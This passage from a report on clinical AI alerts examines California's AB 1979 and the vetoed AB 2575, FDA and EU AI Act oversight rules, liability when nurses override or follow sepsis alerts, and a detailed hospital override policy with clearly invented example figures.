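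Lawyers' summaries can blur this distinction. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) says hospitals must take reasonable steps to ensure that a provider "exercises" independent judgement. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) follows the text more closely, describing a duty to preserve the provider's ability to exercise it.

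The signed law also bans hospitals outright from using AI to independently perform any clinical function reserved for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in such a function. It does not ban using AI to direct licensed staff, so an alert that directs nurses is lawful if the hospital has taken reasonable steps to preserve their judgement.

The first ban could affect automatic orders. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a report in Chinese, lists ordering tests and prescribing as examples of tasks AI may not carry out alone. A system that orders a blood test whenever a score crosses a threshold might therefore break the law, while one that prompts a nurse to assess the patient and place the order probably would not. But neither the office of Mia Bonta, the bill's author, nor the nurses' union could name an AI system now in use that the law would prohibit.

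By then the law's opponents had largely dropped their opposition. In May, Farouk (2026), writing for the California Hospital Association in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, had urged Assembly members to vote against the bill unless they amended it. A later *Legislative Analysis* (2026) by the Medical Board of California still listed Kaiser Permanente, the hospital association and Epic, the maker of the sepsis model, as opponents of the July version. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* gives the association's final position as neutral. The California Medical Association also became neutral, according to World Journal. These changes suggest that both associations expect the law to have little effect on how hospitals use alerts.

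### The protection that Newsom vetoed

The 18 June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have forbidden employers to retaliate against a worker "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," the output of a CDS system. A worker who suffered retaliation could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law.

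The bill's April draft forbade retaliation for an override that the worker considered appropriate, or for complying with technology that the employer had approved (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2575 (Ortega)*, 2026). The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) reports that this wording raised concern at its committee's 17 April meeting that staff might escape professional accountability altogether. Legislators then added "solely" as a concession and stated that the protection did not affect a worker's duty to meet the standard of care, the skill and care that reasonably careful professionals would show in the same circumstances.

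They made other concessions too. The April draft required hospitals to give staff written notice of how each system worked at least 90 days before first using it, and to tell them that they could override it. By June, hospitals only had to give a list of their systems and a summary of each to staff who asked. The summary of the final version (4 September) in CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) doesn't mention disclosure.

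Hospitals still opposed the bill. In its letter of 18 August, the coalition led by the California Hospital Association added that a hospital could be liable for correcting an error through peer review, in which clinicians examine a colleague's care. The association later wrote in a summary of the bill that a hospital could not have acted against a worker "even when a patient is harmed."

Under the June text of the bill, a nurse who rejected a sepsis alert without looking at the patient would still have breached the standard of care, because the bill expressly left that duty in place. The hospital could have disciplined her for failing to assess the patient, but it would have had to show that this was its real reason. Some hospitals might have let a bad override pass to avoid that dispute.

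The word "solely" also gave nurses weak protection. If a hospital dismissed a nurse and cited both an override and a late entry in the patient's chart, she would have to prove that the late entry was a pretext. Few employers would record the override as their only reason.

Newsom's objections were similar to both of these points. Holland & Knight reports that he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical as a test of evidence and said the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged the Legislature to return to the subject.

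The governor's second objection looks easier to meet than the first. A new bill could let independent clinicians decide whether an override was reasonable, as reviewers did in the studies of medication alerts, and leave the Labor Commissioner to decide whether the employer had retaliated. Replacing "solely" is harder. If protection applies whenever the override is one of the reasons for the discipline, hospitals will again say that they can't act on dangerous mistakes.

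### What the signed law leaves out

Azra Bihorac writes in *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) that California left professional judgment with clinicians but did not enact the protections for clinicians who disagree with an algorithm. AB 1979 has no rule against retaliation and no procedure for a nurse to complain.

The text doesn't define "reasonable steps". In a dispute like Melissa Beebe's at UC Davis, the hospital could argue that it met the duty because a nurse who doubted an alert could call a physician. The nurse could reply that her judgement isn't independent if she needs someone else's permission to act on it. The text partly supports her, because it covers every licensed provider acting within their scope of practice, including nurses. But it doesn't specify whether a hospital may require approval first.

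The law's enforcement provisions are also weak. Violations by physicians fall under the state's two medical boards. Licensing boards can seek a court order when a violation amounts to practising without a licence, and they keep any other remedies they already have. The signed text omits a provision in the April version that, according to the Medical Board, treated violations as unfair competition, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 each.

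Many older alerts are probably outside the law, which defines a CDS system as an AI system. California defines AI as a system that can infer from its inputs how to produce outputs. A model trained on data from past patients to predict sepsis plainly qualifies, but a fixed rule like the one in the SCREEN trial probably doesn't. A nurse could therefore have a legal claim to independent judgement about one sepsis alert but not about another that looks identical on the screen.

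Two other laws that Newsom signed fill small parts of the gap. Senate Bill (SB) 503 requires developers to give hospitals documents on a CDS system's training data, performance and foreseeable risks, and requires hospitals to monitor the system for bias. Nurses still have no right under the law to see those documents.

SB 947, in force from July 2027, bars employers from disciplining or dismissing workers on the basis of software output alone and requires a person to corroborate the decision with other evidence. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, counts limits on AI in dismissals and surveillance among Newsom's concessions to unions. The law could help a nurse whose hospital uses software to rank staff by how quickly they answer alerts, but not one whose manager personally reviewed her override and decided to punish her for it.

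### Other states and Congress

Several states have addressed who makes the clinical decision, but most have not addressed discipline. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reports that some make clear that providers retain independent professional judgement when they use AI, and that several prohibit health plans from making clinical decisions with AI unless a clinician is involved. The health plan laws protect patients from an insurer's software and have little to do with a hospital's alerts. Texas allows practitioners to use AI recommendations on diagnosis and treatment if they stay within the scope of their licence and review the records the AI creates. This makes the practitioner responsible for the decision but doesn't protect their job.

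The Right to Override Act (S. 2997), introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would address overrides nationally, but it gives staff no rights unless Congress passes it. Passing it may be politically difficult because President Trump's December 2025 executive order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI, according to National Law Review.

### When an alert counts as a medical device

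The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some software counts as one. Congress exempted certain CDS in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices and laboratory instruments.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
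- It supports a health professional's decisions by offering recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The last condition is the closest federal device law comes to giving clinicians a right to disagree. A drug-interaction warning that names both drugs and cites the evidence can meet it easily, but a black-box score can meet it only if the developer finds a way to explain the result so that a clinician can check it.

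Urgency also counts against an exemption. The FDA reasons in its guidance that someone making a time-critical decision may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation, and is more likely to accept it because of automation bias. Alerts for sepsis and sudden deterioration are therefore unlikely to qualify, even when they list their reasons. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance to be more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. Independent review is still required because it is in the statute.

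Like the IMDRF's categories, the exemption depends on the developer's intended use, so it doesn't determine who has authority on a ward. A developer might qualify by designing an alert for independent review, and a hospital could then attach a protocol that makes the review pointless.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further than American federal law by expressly addressing the power to override. It classes AI as "high-risk" if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the device before it goes on sale. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly and stop it. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse the output."

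Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

Because the Act requires the overseer to have authority, a hospital can't satisfy it by naming someone who has no power to reject an alert. But the Act doesn't say that the overseer has to be the nurse who receives the alert. A hospital could assign oversight to a physician and still require nurses to follow the protocol until the physician released them, which is the arrangement Beebe described. The two articles also don't protect an overseer from discipline for a decision that turns out badly.

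The EU has also given hospitals and developers more time by postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

### Liability when staff follow or override an alert

To win a malpractice suit, a patient generally has to show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and injured them as a result. The clinician may have acted reasonably or unreasonably whether the alert was right or wrong, which gives four possible cases.

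| | The alert was right | The alert was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff followed it | Little risk, unless they carried out the treatment badly | Liability is possible if the action injured the patient and a careful clinician would have noticed the mistake |
| Staff overrode it | The greatest risk, because the record shows a warning that staff rejected before the injury | Usually no claim, because the override spared the patient an unneeded action |

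Overriding a correct alert is the riskiest case, but it is not automatically negligent. In the imaginary sepsis system described earlier, about 30% of alerts are right. A nurse might examine a patient who looks well, find another explanation for the fast heart rate, tell the physician and arrange to check again in an hour. If the patient turns out to have sepsis, she was mistaken, but a careful nurse could have made the same decision. A nurse who closed the alert without going to the bedside would be much harder to defend.

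Following a wrong alert isn't a complete defence either. If Adam Hart had given a large volume of fluid to a woman with a dialysis catheter and she had been injured, her lawyer would have asked why he ignored the catheter he could see. He could have cited the protocol and the charge nurse's instruction. That would have strengthened the case against the hospital but might not have cleared him.

Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, so a claim over a nurse's override usually becomes a claim against the hospital. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for instance by keeping an alert it knows is unreliable or by writing a protocol that makes no exception for patients it could endanger. A developer may be liable for a defective product or for failing to warn of its limits, although courts have had few chances to decide how those rules apply to clinical AI.

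### Superseding cause

A defendant can avoid liability for an injury by showing that a later event, called a superseding cause, broke the legal connection between its conduct and the harm. A developer whose model wrongly rated a patient as safe could argue that the physician's failure to overrule the model was a superseding cause.

Under comparative fault, the jury divides responsibility among the parties. Suppose damages are $1 million and the jury assigns 40% of the fault to the developer, 35% to the hospital and 25% to a nurse the hospital employs. Leaving aside special rules on who pays, the developer would owe $400,000 and the hospital would normally cover the other $600,000. If the nurse's failure to override were instead a superseding cause, the developer would owe nothing, and the hospital and nurse would owe the full $1 million.

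AB 2575 would have barred developers and hospitals from arguing that a worker's failure to override was a superseding cause. It would not have changed the comparative fault rules, so the developer in this example could still have argued that its share should be 10% instead of 40%. The developer could also have presented other evidence on causation and on whether the harm was foreseeable. This provision would have removed only the superseding-cause argument, although the hospitals' coalition called the bill's liability provisions unprecedented.

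Under California's Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system already can't escape liability by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. After the veto, a developer can still argue that the person who didn't stop the AI is to blame.

How often that defence would work is uncertain. Courts are usually reluctant to treat a foreseeable later mistake as superseding, and research on automation bias makes it very foreseeable that some clinicians will accept wrong output. The defence would also do little for a hospital whose own nurse made the mistake, since the hospital is normally liable for its employees' mistakes. It would be more useful to developers, and to hospitals where the physician who failed to override was not an employee.

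AB 1979 might make the defence a little stronger. Under the law, clinicians retain the ability to use independent judgement, so a developer can cite it as evidence that the physician was free to reject the output. The new law could therefore make it easier to blame staff in California for not overriding an alert, while nothing in it stops their employer from punishing them if they do override one.

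### What mock jurors decide

Few malpractice cases about clinical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have tested ordinary people's reactions to hypothetical cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each person in a representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios. An AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in all four scenarios. Participants then judged the physician's decision.

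When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, participants did not similarly favour physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Sepsis protocols generally call for standard care, so the result suggests that a clinician who overrides a sepsis alert takes a larger legal risk than one who follows it.

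In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 US adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions an AI had missed it too, and in others the AI had found it. For the brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient when the AI had found the problem, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it. For the cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%.

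The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the AI's output changed how people judged the mistake. An alert log could have the same effect in court. A nurse who missed sepsis might seem more careless if the system had warned her than if it had missed the sepsis too.

Participants tended to be more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. This matters for sepsis alerts because most of them are false. Jurors who might otherwise assume that a nurse dismissed a reliable alarm may understand why she examined the patient and waited if they learn that seven in ten such warnings are wrong. A hospital that measures its alerts' PPV therefore has evidence that could protect its staff.

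Both experiments have limits. Participants read short descriptions, without expert witnesses, lawyers' arguments or a discussion with other jurors. All the cases involved an injured patient, as real lawsuits do, so the results don't cover the many overrides that harm nobody. The defendants were physicians, and jurors might be more lenient toward a nurse who had less authority, or harsher if they think nurses should defer to the system.

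### Discipline is a separate risk

Beebe worried mostly about her employer. A hospital can discipline a nurse for breaking a rule even if the patient is unharmed, and it doesn't have to discipline a nurse because her patient sues.

| | Malpractice claim | Workplace discipline | Licensing complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A court, unless the parties settle | The employer, and sometimes an arbitrator | The professional board |
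| Main issue | Whether substandard care injured the patient | Whether the worker broke a rule or performed badly | Whether the worker met professional standards |
| Does it require an injury? | Yes | No | No |

An action that lowers the risk of discipline can raise the risk of a lawsuit, and vice versa. If Beebe had refused to draw the blood, the negative test suggests that a malpractice claim would have been very unlikely, but by her account she could have faced discipline. A rule on superseding cause would not have protected her from that. If she had followed a protocol that injured a patient, her employer would have had little reason to punish her, but the patient could have sued, and a rule against retaliation would not have stopped the lawsuit.

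A general California law protects hospital staff from retaliation when they complain about the quality of care. A nurse who reports that an alert is dangerous has a good claim to that protection, but one who overrides it without reporting it may not.

Union contracts can address some of these issues without new legislation. In 2026, nurses in New York and at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh won AI clauses in their contracts. How much such clauses help with overrides depends on their wording. A duty to consult nurses before introducing an AI system may lead to better alerts, but it doesn't protect a nurse who overrides one. To protect that nurse, a contract would have to state that staff may override an alert on clinical grounds and that the hospital may not punish a reasonable override.

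Even a contract that doesn't mention AI may help a nurse who overrides an alert. Many American union contracts allow discipline only for "just cause" and let the union take a dispute to an independent arbitrator. The arbitrator can ask whether the nurse knew the rule, whether the rule was reasonable and whether the hospital applied it to everyone. If a hospital tells reporters that its sepsis protocol is only a recommendation, it will have trouble convincing an arbitrator that a nurse deserved discipline for departing from it.

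Arbitration also avoids part of Newsom's objection to AB 2575, because the union and the hospital can agree on an arbitrator who understands clinical work or call expert witnesses. But nurses not covered by a union contract would still depend on the hospital's own policy.

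## How should an override work, step by step?

The law leaves most of the details to hospitals, so each hospital needs its own policy on what staff do when they disagree with an alert. The policy should let the person at the bedside override the alert quickly, make sure somebody checks the patient again, and create a record the hospital can use to improve the alert.

This section's example is an imaginary 70-year-old man with heart failure who had a bowel operation two days ago. At 2 a.m. his heart rate is 108 and his temperature is 38.1°C, and the hospital's system flags him for possible sepsis. His nurse thinks he is in pain. The table lists the eight steps of a policy that would cover his case. Steps marked "judgement", and all the time limits, rest on expert advice or reasoning, not on studies that tested them.

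| Step | Typical failure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the alert, set its threshold and decide what it can require | The hospital relies on the developer's accuracy figures | Evidence for local testing; judgement for the rest |
| 2. State who may override what | A second opinion turns into a request for permission | Mostly judgement |
| 3. Record the reason | Staff choose the quickest answer | Evidence that reasons can be unreliable; judgement on the best format |
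| 4. Make another plan and set a time to reassess | Nobody carries out the plan | Evidence of the failure; judgement on the remedy |
| 5. Settle disagreements | The patient waits while staff look for someone senior | Judgement |
| 6. Pass on unanswered alerts | Everyone assumes that someone else is responding | Evidence of the failure; judgement on the time limits |
| 7. Switch off a faulty alert | Nobody on duty has the power to do it | Judgement |
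| 8. Review the alert | Reviews stop soon after the launch | Some evidence for refining alerts; judgement on how to run the committee |

### Test the alert before staff see it

The system should first record alerts without showing them to staff, while reviewers check which flagged patients had sepsis. UC San Diego and Duke did this with their own models. Local testing has stronger evidence than the other steps, including the results of Epic's original sepsis model at Michigan.

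*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), advises hospitals to ask developers how they tested a tool and whether they will validate or adjust it on a sample resembling the hospital's own patients. The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals, and CHAI works with health systems and technology companies.

A silent run can be short. To measure a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 30% to within five percentage points, reviewers need roughly 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05² alerts, or about 320. A hospital with 15 alerts a day would have that many in about three weeks.

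Reviewers also have to look for sepsis among patients without an alert, because checking only the flagged patients can't show whom the system missed. They should note whether doctors had already started treatment when each alert appeared, because a correct alert is of little use if the patient is already on antibiotics.

The hospital can then use real numbers to choose a threshold. In the imaginary hospital described earlier, a stricter threshold halved the number of alerts but doubled the number of missed patients. The nurses who will answer the alerts should help choose the threshold, since they know how many extra checks they can do on a night shift.

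The silent run won't show whether the message reaches the right person. The US government's health technology office, ONC, publishes the SAFER Guides, checklists hospitals use to assess the safety of their electronic records. ONC's *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support* (2025) recommends trying out alerts before launch and again in the live system, using test patients.

### Decide who may override what

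Before launch, the hospital must also decide how much authority the alert has over each action that may follow it. For the man on the surgical ward, the policy might look like this.

| Action | Authority of the alert | Who may depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the patient within 30 minutes | Directive | The nurse may ask a colleague to do it, or see a sicker patient first and tell the charge nurse |
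| Tell a physician | Directive if the patient has a danger sign, such as low blood pressure; otherwise advisory | The nurse, after an examination that finds no danger sign |
| Draw blood for a lactate test | Advisory | The nurse or the physician |
| Give fluids or antibiotics | Advisory | The physician decides whether to order them; the nurse may refuse to give a dose that seems unsafe |

This gives nurses more authority than the draft policy at the University of Toledo, under which only the physician can cancel the lactate test.

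Each person's power to override has to match their scope of practice. A nurse who can't prescribe antibiotics can't decide whether to withhold a prescription, but she can decide whether to start a test that the hospital allows nurses to order. The *Right to Override Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would require hospitals to let professionals override AI output "in a timely manner" if they judge this appropriate for the patient. The bill refers to their judgement at the time of the override, so a hospital couldn't decide that an override wasn't allowed just because it turned out badly.

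Some overrides deserve a second opinion, which the hospital could require if the patient has recently had surgery or has a weak immune system, if the system flags the same patient again after an override, or if the nurse is newly qualified. The junior doctors in the simulated intensive care ward often asked for help, which modestly supports making help easy to get. But they were judging drug doses, and the help was hypothetical.

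The policy should state whether a nurse needs permission to override an alert or only a second opinion, because a phone call to a physician can be either, as the dispute over UC Davis's rules shows. If she needs permission, the alert's recommendation stands until someone approves the override, but with only a second opinion, her decision stands while a colleague comes to look.

In this case, the nurse finds the man alert, with normal blood pressure and a painful wound. She decides not to draw blood yet. Because he has just had surgery, she asks the charge nurse to examine him too.

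### Record a reason that somebody can use

The software can let staff close an alert without a reason, choose one from a short list, or type an explanation. Closing it without a reason takes a second, but the hospital then can't tell a careful decision from a habitual one. A list gives the hospital answers it can count, though the quickest answer to select may not be the true one. Typed comments can reveal faults that nobody thought to put on a list, but take longer to write and analyse.

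Recorded override reasons can be badly wrong. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the outpatient study of drug-interaction alerts, compared prescribers' reasons with their patients' charts. In 121 of the overrides that reviewers considered appropriate, prescribers promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the charts showed that they did so in only 43 (35.5%). Some prescribers also stated that the patient had already taken the drugs together, but the researchers found no evidence of this.

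Some of the monitoring may have happened without being charted, and nurses responding to sepsis alerts may record their reasons more or less accurately than these prescribers did. Still, a hospital should check the reasons staff record, especially if they must give one to get past the screen.

For wording the list of reasons, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, offer six broad groups and 28 narrower ones, with short example phrases for each. They want the phrases to be brief, specific and open to only one interpretation. They also advise hospitals to avoid wording that might insult patients, who can increasingly read their own records. The examples are informed judgement, based on interviews with four experts and a workgroup's comments, and there is no evidence here that staff will answer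 more truthfully.

A good list is useful mainly because each answer points to a different fix. The table adapts some of the examples to a sepsis alert.

| Reason on the screen | What the hospital should suspect if many staff choose it |
|---|---|
| Already treating | The alert arrives too late |
| Awaiting test result | The alert repeats too soon |
| Another cause, such as pain | The model confuses other conditions with sepsis |
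| Risk of harm from treatment | The protocol lacks an exception |
| Not my role | The system alerts the wrong person |
| Not enough time | The ward has too many alerts or too few staff |

"Not enough time" is an awkward override reason for a hospital to list, because it documents a staffing problem. But if the list leaves it out, a busy nurse has to choose a false reason or leave the alert unanswered.

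A short list with an optional comment is probably the best compromise. ONC also recommends giving users a way to send feedback about an alert without leaving their work. A nurse could then report that the alert uses an old temperature reading, separately from her reason for the override.

### Turn the override into a plan

Staff who override an alert should record what they will do instead and when they will check the patient again. The nurse on the surgical ward might record that she is giving pain relief and will recheck the man at 3 a.m. She would call a physician sooner if his blood pressure fell or he became confused.

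Boxwala and colleagues include phrases that could support such a plan, such as "Remind me in ____," "Awaiting ____" and "Followup scheduled." But prescribers often didn't record the monitoring they had promised, which suggests that a phrase in a log isn't enough. The software should turn the plan into a task with a due time and show it to whoever is looking after the patient then. Otherwise the reminder may go to a nurse whose shift has ended.

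The hospital must also decide how long an override silences the alert. The silences in SCREEN and COMPOSER lasted at least 8 hours. This spares staff repeated alerts about a patient they have just assessed, but sepsis can develop within that time. The hospital could end the silence early if the patient clearly worsens, such as when blood pressure drops. That exception needs its own silent test, because patients' readings fluctuate and a rule that is too loose would bring back the repeated alerts.

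### Settle disagreements while protecting the patient

Suppose the charge nurse examines the man and thinks he has sepsis. She wants to start the fluids in the protocol, under a standing order. His nurse objects that a large volume could be dangerous because of his heart failure. A chain of command tells them whom to call and how long to wait:

- The two nurses examine him together and try to agree within 10 minutes.
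- If they can't, they call the ward physician, who has 15 minutes to give a decision or come to the bedside.
- If the physician doesn't respond, or either nurse still thinks the plan is unsafe, they call the senior physician on duty.
- If he gets worse at any point, either nurse can call the rapid response team without asking anyone.

The policy must also cover what happens to the patient in the meantime. Staff can go ahead with everything they agree on, such as moving him closer to the nurses' station, repeating his vital signs and preparing for a blood test. They should withhold the disputed treatment until a physician decides, unless he develops a danger sign listed in the policy. Waiting puts him at risk if he does have sepsis, which is why the time limits are short.

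In Adam Hart's dispute over fluids, the physician who changed the plan happened to overhear the argument. A chain of command ensures that a physician hears about such a dispute even if none is nearby.

If the physician decides on fluids and the nurse still considers them dangerous, the policy should let her decline to give them, record why, and help hand the task to someone else. That keeps her from having to act against her professional duty, but it doesn't let her prevent the treatment. The senior physician then makes the final decision and is accountable for it.

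None of the trials of sepsis and deterioration alerts tested a chain of command like this one, so the hospital should measure how often staff use it, whether people answer in time, and how patients fare. If physicians miss the time limit on most nights, that is a sign that the hospital needs more cover or a different person to call.

### Pass unanswered alerts to a named person

An alert that nobody answers may be more dangerous than one a nurse disagrees with, because the nurse has at least seen it. In both SCREEN and TREWS, staff answered many alerts late or not at all.

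If the man's nurse doesn't respond within 15 minutes, the system could notify the charge nurse, and after another 15 minutes a nurse on the rapid response team. Each message should go to a named person on that night's rota, because if it goes to "the ward team", everyone can assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

The person who receives the message needs time to act on it. If staff answered as slowly as the TREWS clinicians did, 47 of every 100 alerts would still be unanswered when a one-hour limit ran out. At 15 alerts a day, charge nurses and the rapid response team would get about seven extra calls, most of them about patients without sepsis. A hospital that expects that many calls should raise the threshold or provide more staff before it shortens the time limit.

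The log should also distinguish between opening the message and examining the patient. If opening the message ends the response timer, a busy nurse can satisfy the rule with one click, and the patient may still go unseen.

### Give someone the power to switch it off

An alert can fail suddenly, for instance when a software update changes how the system reads laboratory results, so somebody on duty must be able to switch it off at any hour. This could be an on-call physician who knows the system, with a nurse manager as backup. Either of them should be able to turn the alert off alone, but the review committee should approve turning it back on.

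Duke-Margolis (2026) argues that health systems need to define who owns the risks of a clinical AI tool throughout its life. An alert's owner should know who can stop it, who tells the wards and who contacts the developer.

ONC recommends statistical checks for unusual changes in the number of alerts, especially after upgrades. These checks work better over a week than over a day. If a hospital averages 15 alerts a day, chance alone could produce from about 3 to 27, so a fault that raised the average to 24 might look normal on any single day. Over a week, that fault would produce about 168 alerts instead of 105, well above the 136 or so that chance could explain. Real numbers vary more because of weekends and winter infections, so the hospital should also compare them with similar weeks.

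Too few alerts can be a worse problem than too many, since nobody complains about an alert that doesn't appear. If a hospital averages 15 alerts a day, a day with none would happen by chance less than once in a million days, so the hospital should assume that something has broken.

When the hospital switches off an alert, it has to tell staff immediately, or they may think the silence means nothing is wrong. The system can keep running in the background while technicians look for the fault. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to treat unsafe recommendations and sharp drops in accuracy after an update like other patient safety events. Staff would record them internally and, where appropriate, send details that don't identify patients to a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects such reports in confidence. Other hospitals that use the same product could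 then learn about the fault.

### Review the alert with the people who use it

ONC recommends a committee that includes physicians, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff. It rates the evidence for involving clinical staff in developing and reviewing alerts as medium, and the evidence for monitoring decision-support systems, which includes classifying and analysing overrides, as strong. Each rating covers a group of practices, so the evidence for any single practice may not be as strong. *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025), from AMIA, an association of health informatics specialists, similarly proposes a working group that uses override rates and users' comments to decide which alerts to delete, edit or add.

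The nurses on the committee should include people who still work at the bedside. Brad Goettl of the American Nurses Enterprise told Hagland that redesigning an emergency department requires a triage nurse as well as an expert in nursing software. The committee needs the triage nurse's knowledge of what an alert interrupts as well as the expert's knowledge of how it moves through the record. The U.S. Senate bill goes further and would require committees to have at least as many non-managers as managers, include any union that represents the staff, and meet at least quarterly.

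The committee needs random samples of overrides, of alerts that staff followed, and of patients with sepsis who had no alert. If it looked only at overrides, it would miss the patients who received unnecessary treatment because staff followed a wrong alert. Reviewers should judge each decision before they learn what happened to the patient, because a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless.

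The samples also need to be large enough. If reviewers approve 85% of 50 overrides, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. With 200 overrides, the margin falls to about five points. A small hospital may have to combine several quarters of overrides or share the work with other hospitals.

Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that nearly all health systems now examine AI tools before introducing them, but that checks are weaker 18 months later. One remedy would be for each alert to expire after a year unless the committee renewed it, so that somebody would have to produce evidence that it was still worth having. The alert's owner should get a warning well before the expiry date so that a useful alert doesn't lapse through neglect.

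Joint Commission and CHAI advise checking tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than administrative ones. CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) says that more than 150 health AI leaders helped develop detailed playbooks, which were released in May 2026 and informed a new Joint Commission certification. According to 24x7, the certification is voluntary and covers how an organisation governs and monitors AI, but it doesn't validate individual products. A certified hospital could therefore still have a poor sepsis alert, although it should be more likely to detect the problem.

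### Learn from overrides without using them to punish staff

The committee needs honest records, but staff have little reason to provide them if a manager may use what they write against them. A nurse who fears discipline can follow an alert she believes is wrong, or override it and record whichever reason sounds safest. In both cases the hospital learns less about its alert.

The hospital has to be able to stop a nurse who repeatedly closes alerts without going to see the patient, so override data cannot be completely secret. A workable policy instead limits who can use the data and for what purpose.

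The U.S. Senate bill offers one model. It would bar hospitals from sharing override data about a particular professional, or about a group so small that others could reasonably infer who its members were. "Override data" includes records of when staff followed an alert and when they didn't. The bill would also forbid punishing a professional for an override that met its conditions. Under the bill, punishment includes bad performance reviews, heavier schedules and retaliatory investigations.

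The protection has gaps. The bill permits sharing in legal cases about malpractice, negligence or breaches of the law, so a patient's lawyer might still obtain the data. It's also unclear whether a manager inside the hospital could look up one nurse's overrides, because the bill doesn't define "sharing."

A hospital can fill some of these gaps itself. Before the committee sees the data, an analyst outside the nurses' line of management can replace names with codes and combine small groups, such as by reporting a ward with two night nurses together with several other wards. The policy can also bar managers from ranking staff by override rate or setting a target for it.

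Investigations of individuals would start with an injury, a complaint or a colleague's report, and go through the hospital's usual review of clinical care. Investigators would rely on the patient's chart and interviews, as they would for any other decision. The chart can't be off limits, because other clinicians need to know what the nurse decided and why.

The committee will occasionally find serious misconduct in its data, such as someone repeatedly recording examinations that never took place. The policy should define narrowly and in advance which misconduct justifies an exception to anonymity. A senior clinician who doesn't manage the person could then ask the analyst for the name. Some staff will trust the system less because of this exception, but trust would suffer more if the hospital promised complete anonymity and had to break that promise after the first serious case.

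### What a dashboard would tell the committee

Joint Commission and CHAI recommend an AI dashboard but leave its contents to the hospital. All the figures below are invented and continue the example of the imaginary hospital, which now treats 10,000 patients a quarter, 500 of them with sepsis, and has two shifts a day. The system raises at most one alert per patient. Reviewers check 200 overrides and 200 followed alerts each quarter, and the other figures are complete counts.

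| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | What the committee would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per shift, whole hospital | 7.5 | 12 | Look for a software fault or a change in the patients |
| PPV | 30% | 19% | Find out what the extra wrong alerts have in common |
| Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate | 85% | 93% | Check whether staff improved or the alerts got worse |
| Followed alerts that staff should have overridden | 8% | 20% | Ask staff whether they feel free to disagree |
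| Typical time until someone examined the patient | 18 minutes | 34 minutes | Reduce wrong alerts before pressing staff to respond faster |
| Patients with sepsis who had no alert | 20% | 20% | Read their charts, and avoid raising the threshold for now |
| The same, Black patients | 31% (47 of 150) | 32% (48 of 150) | Check the data the model uses for these patients |
| The same, all other patients | 15% (53 of 350) | 15% (52 of 350) | Use as the comparison |

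Together, the first two rows show that alerts rose from 1,350 to 2,160 over 90 days, but the system still identified 400 patients with sepsis, so all 810 extra alerts were wrong. If more patients had been seriously ill, some of the extra alerts would probably have been right, so a fault is the likelier explanation. The committee should look for a recent update and ask why the weekly count didn't reveal the problem sooner.

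Raising the threshold would be a poor response. It would reduce the number of alerts, but the system would miss more patients than the 100 it already misses, and the fault would remain.

Appropriate overrides probably rose because the alerts got worse. Staff also followed more alerts that they should have overridden. They may have been too busy to think each one through, or a supervisor may have begun to insist that they follow the protocol. The committee can't tell why from the log, so it has to talk to staff on the wards.

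If the typical response time had risen while the number of alerts stayed the same, the committee would check staffing and whether messages were reaching the right people. Here the extra work is enough to explain the slow responses, and disciplining slow responders would punish them for a software fault.

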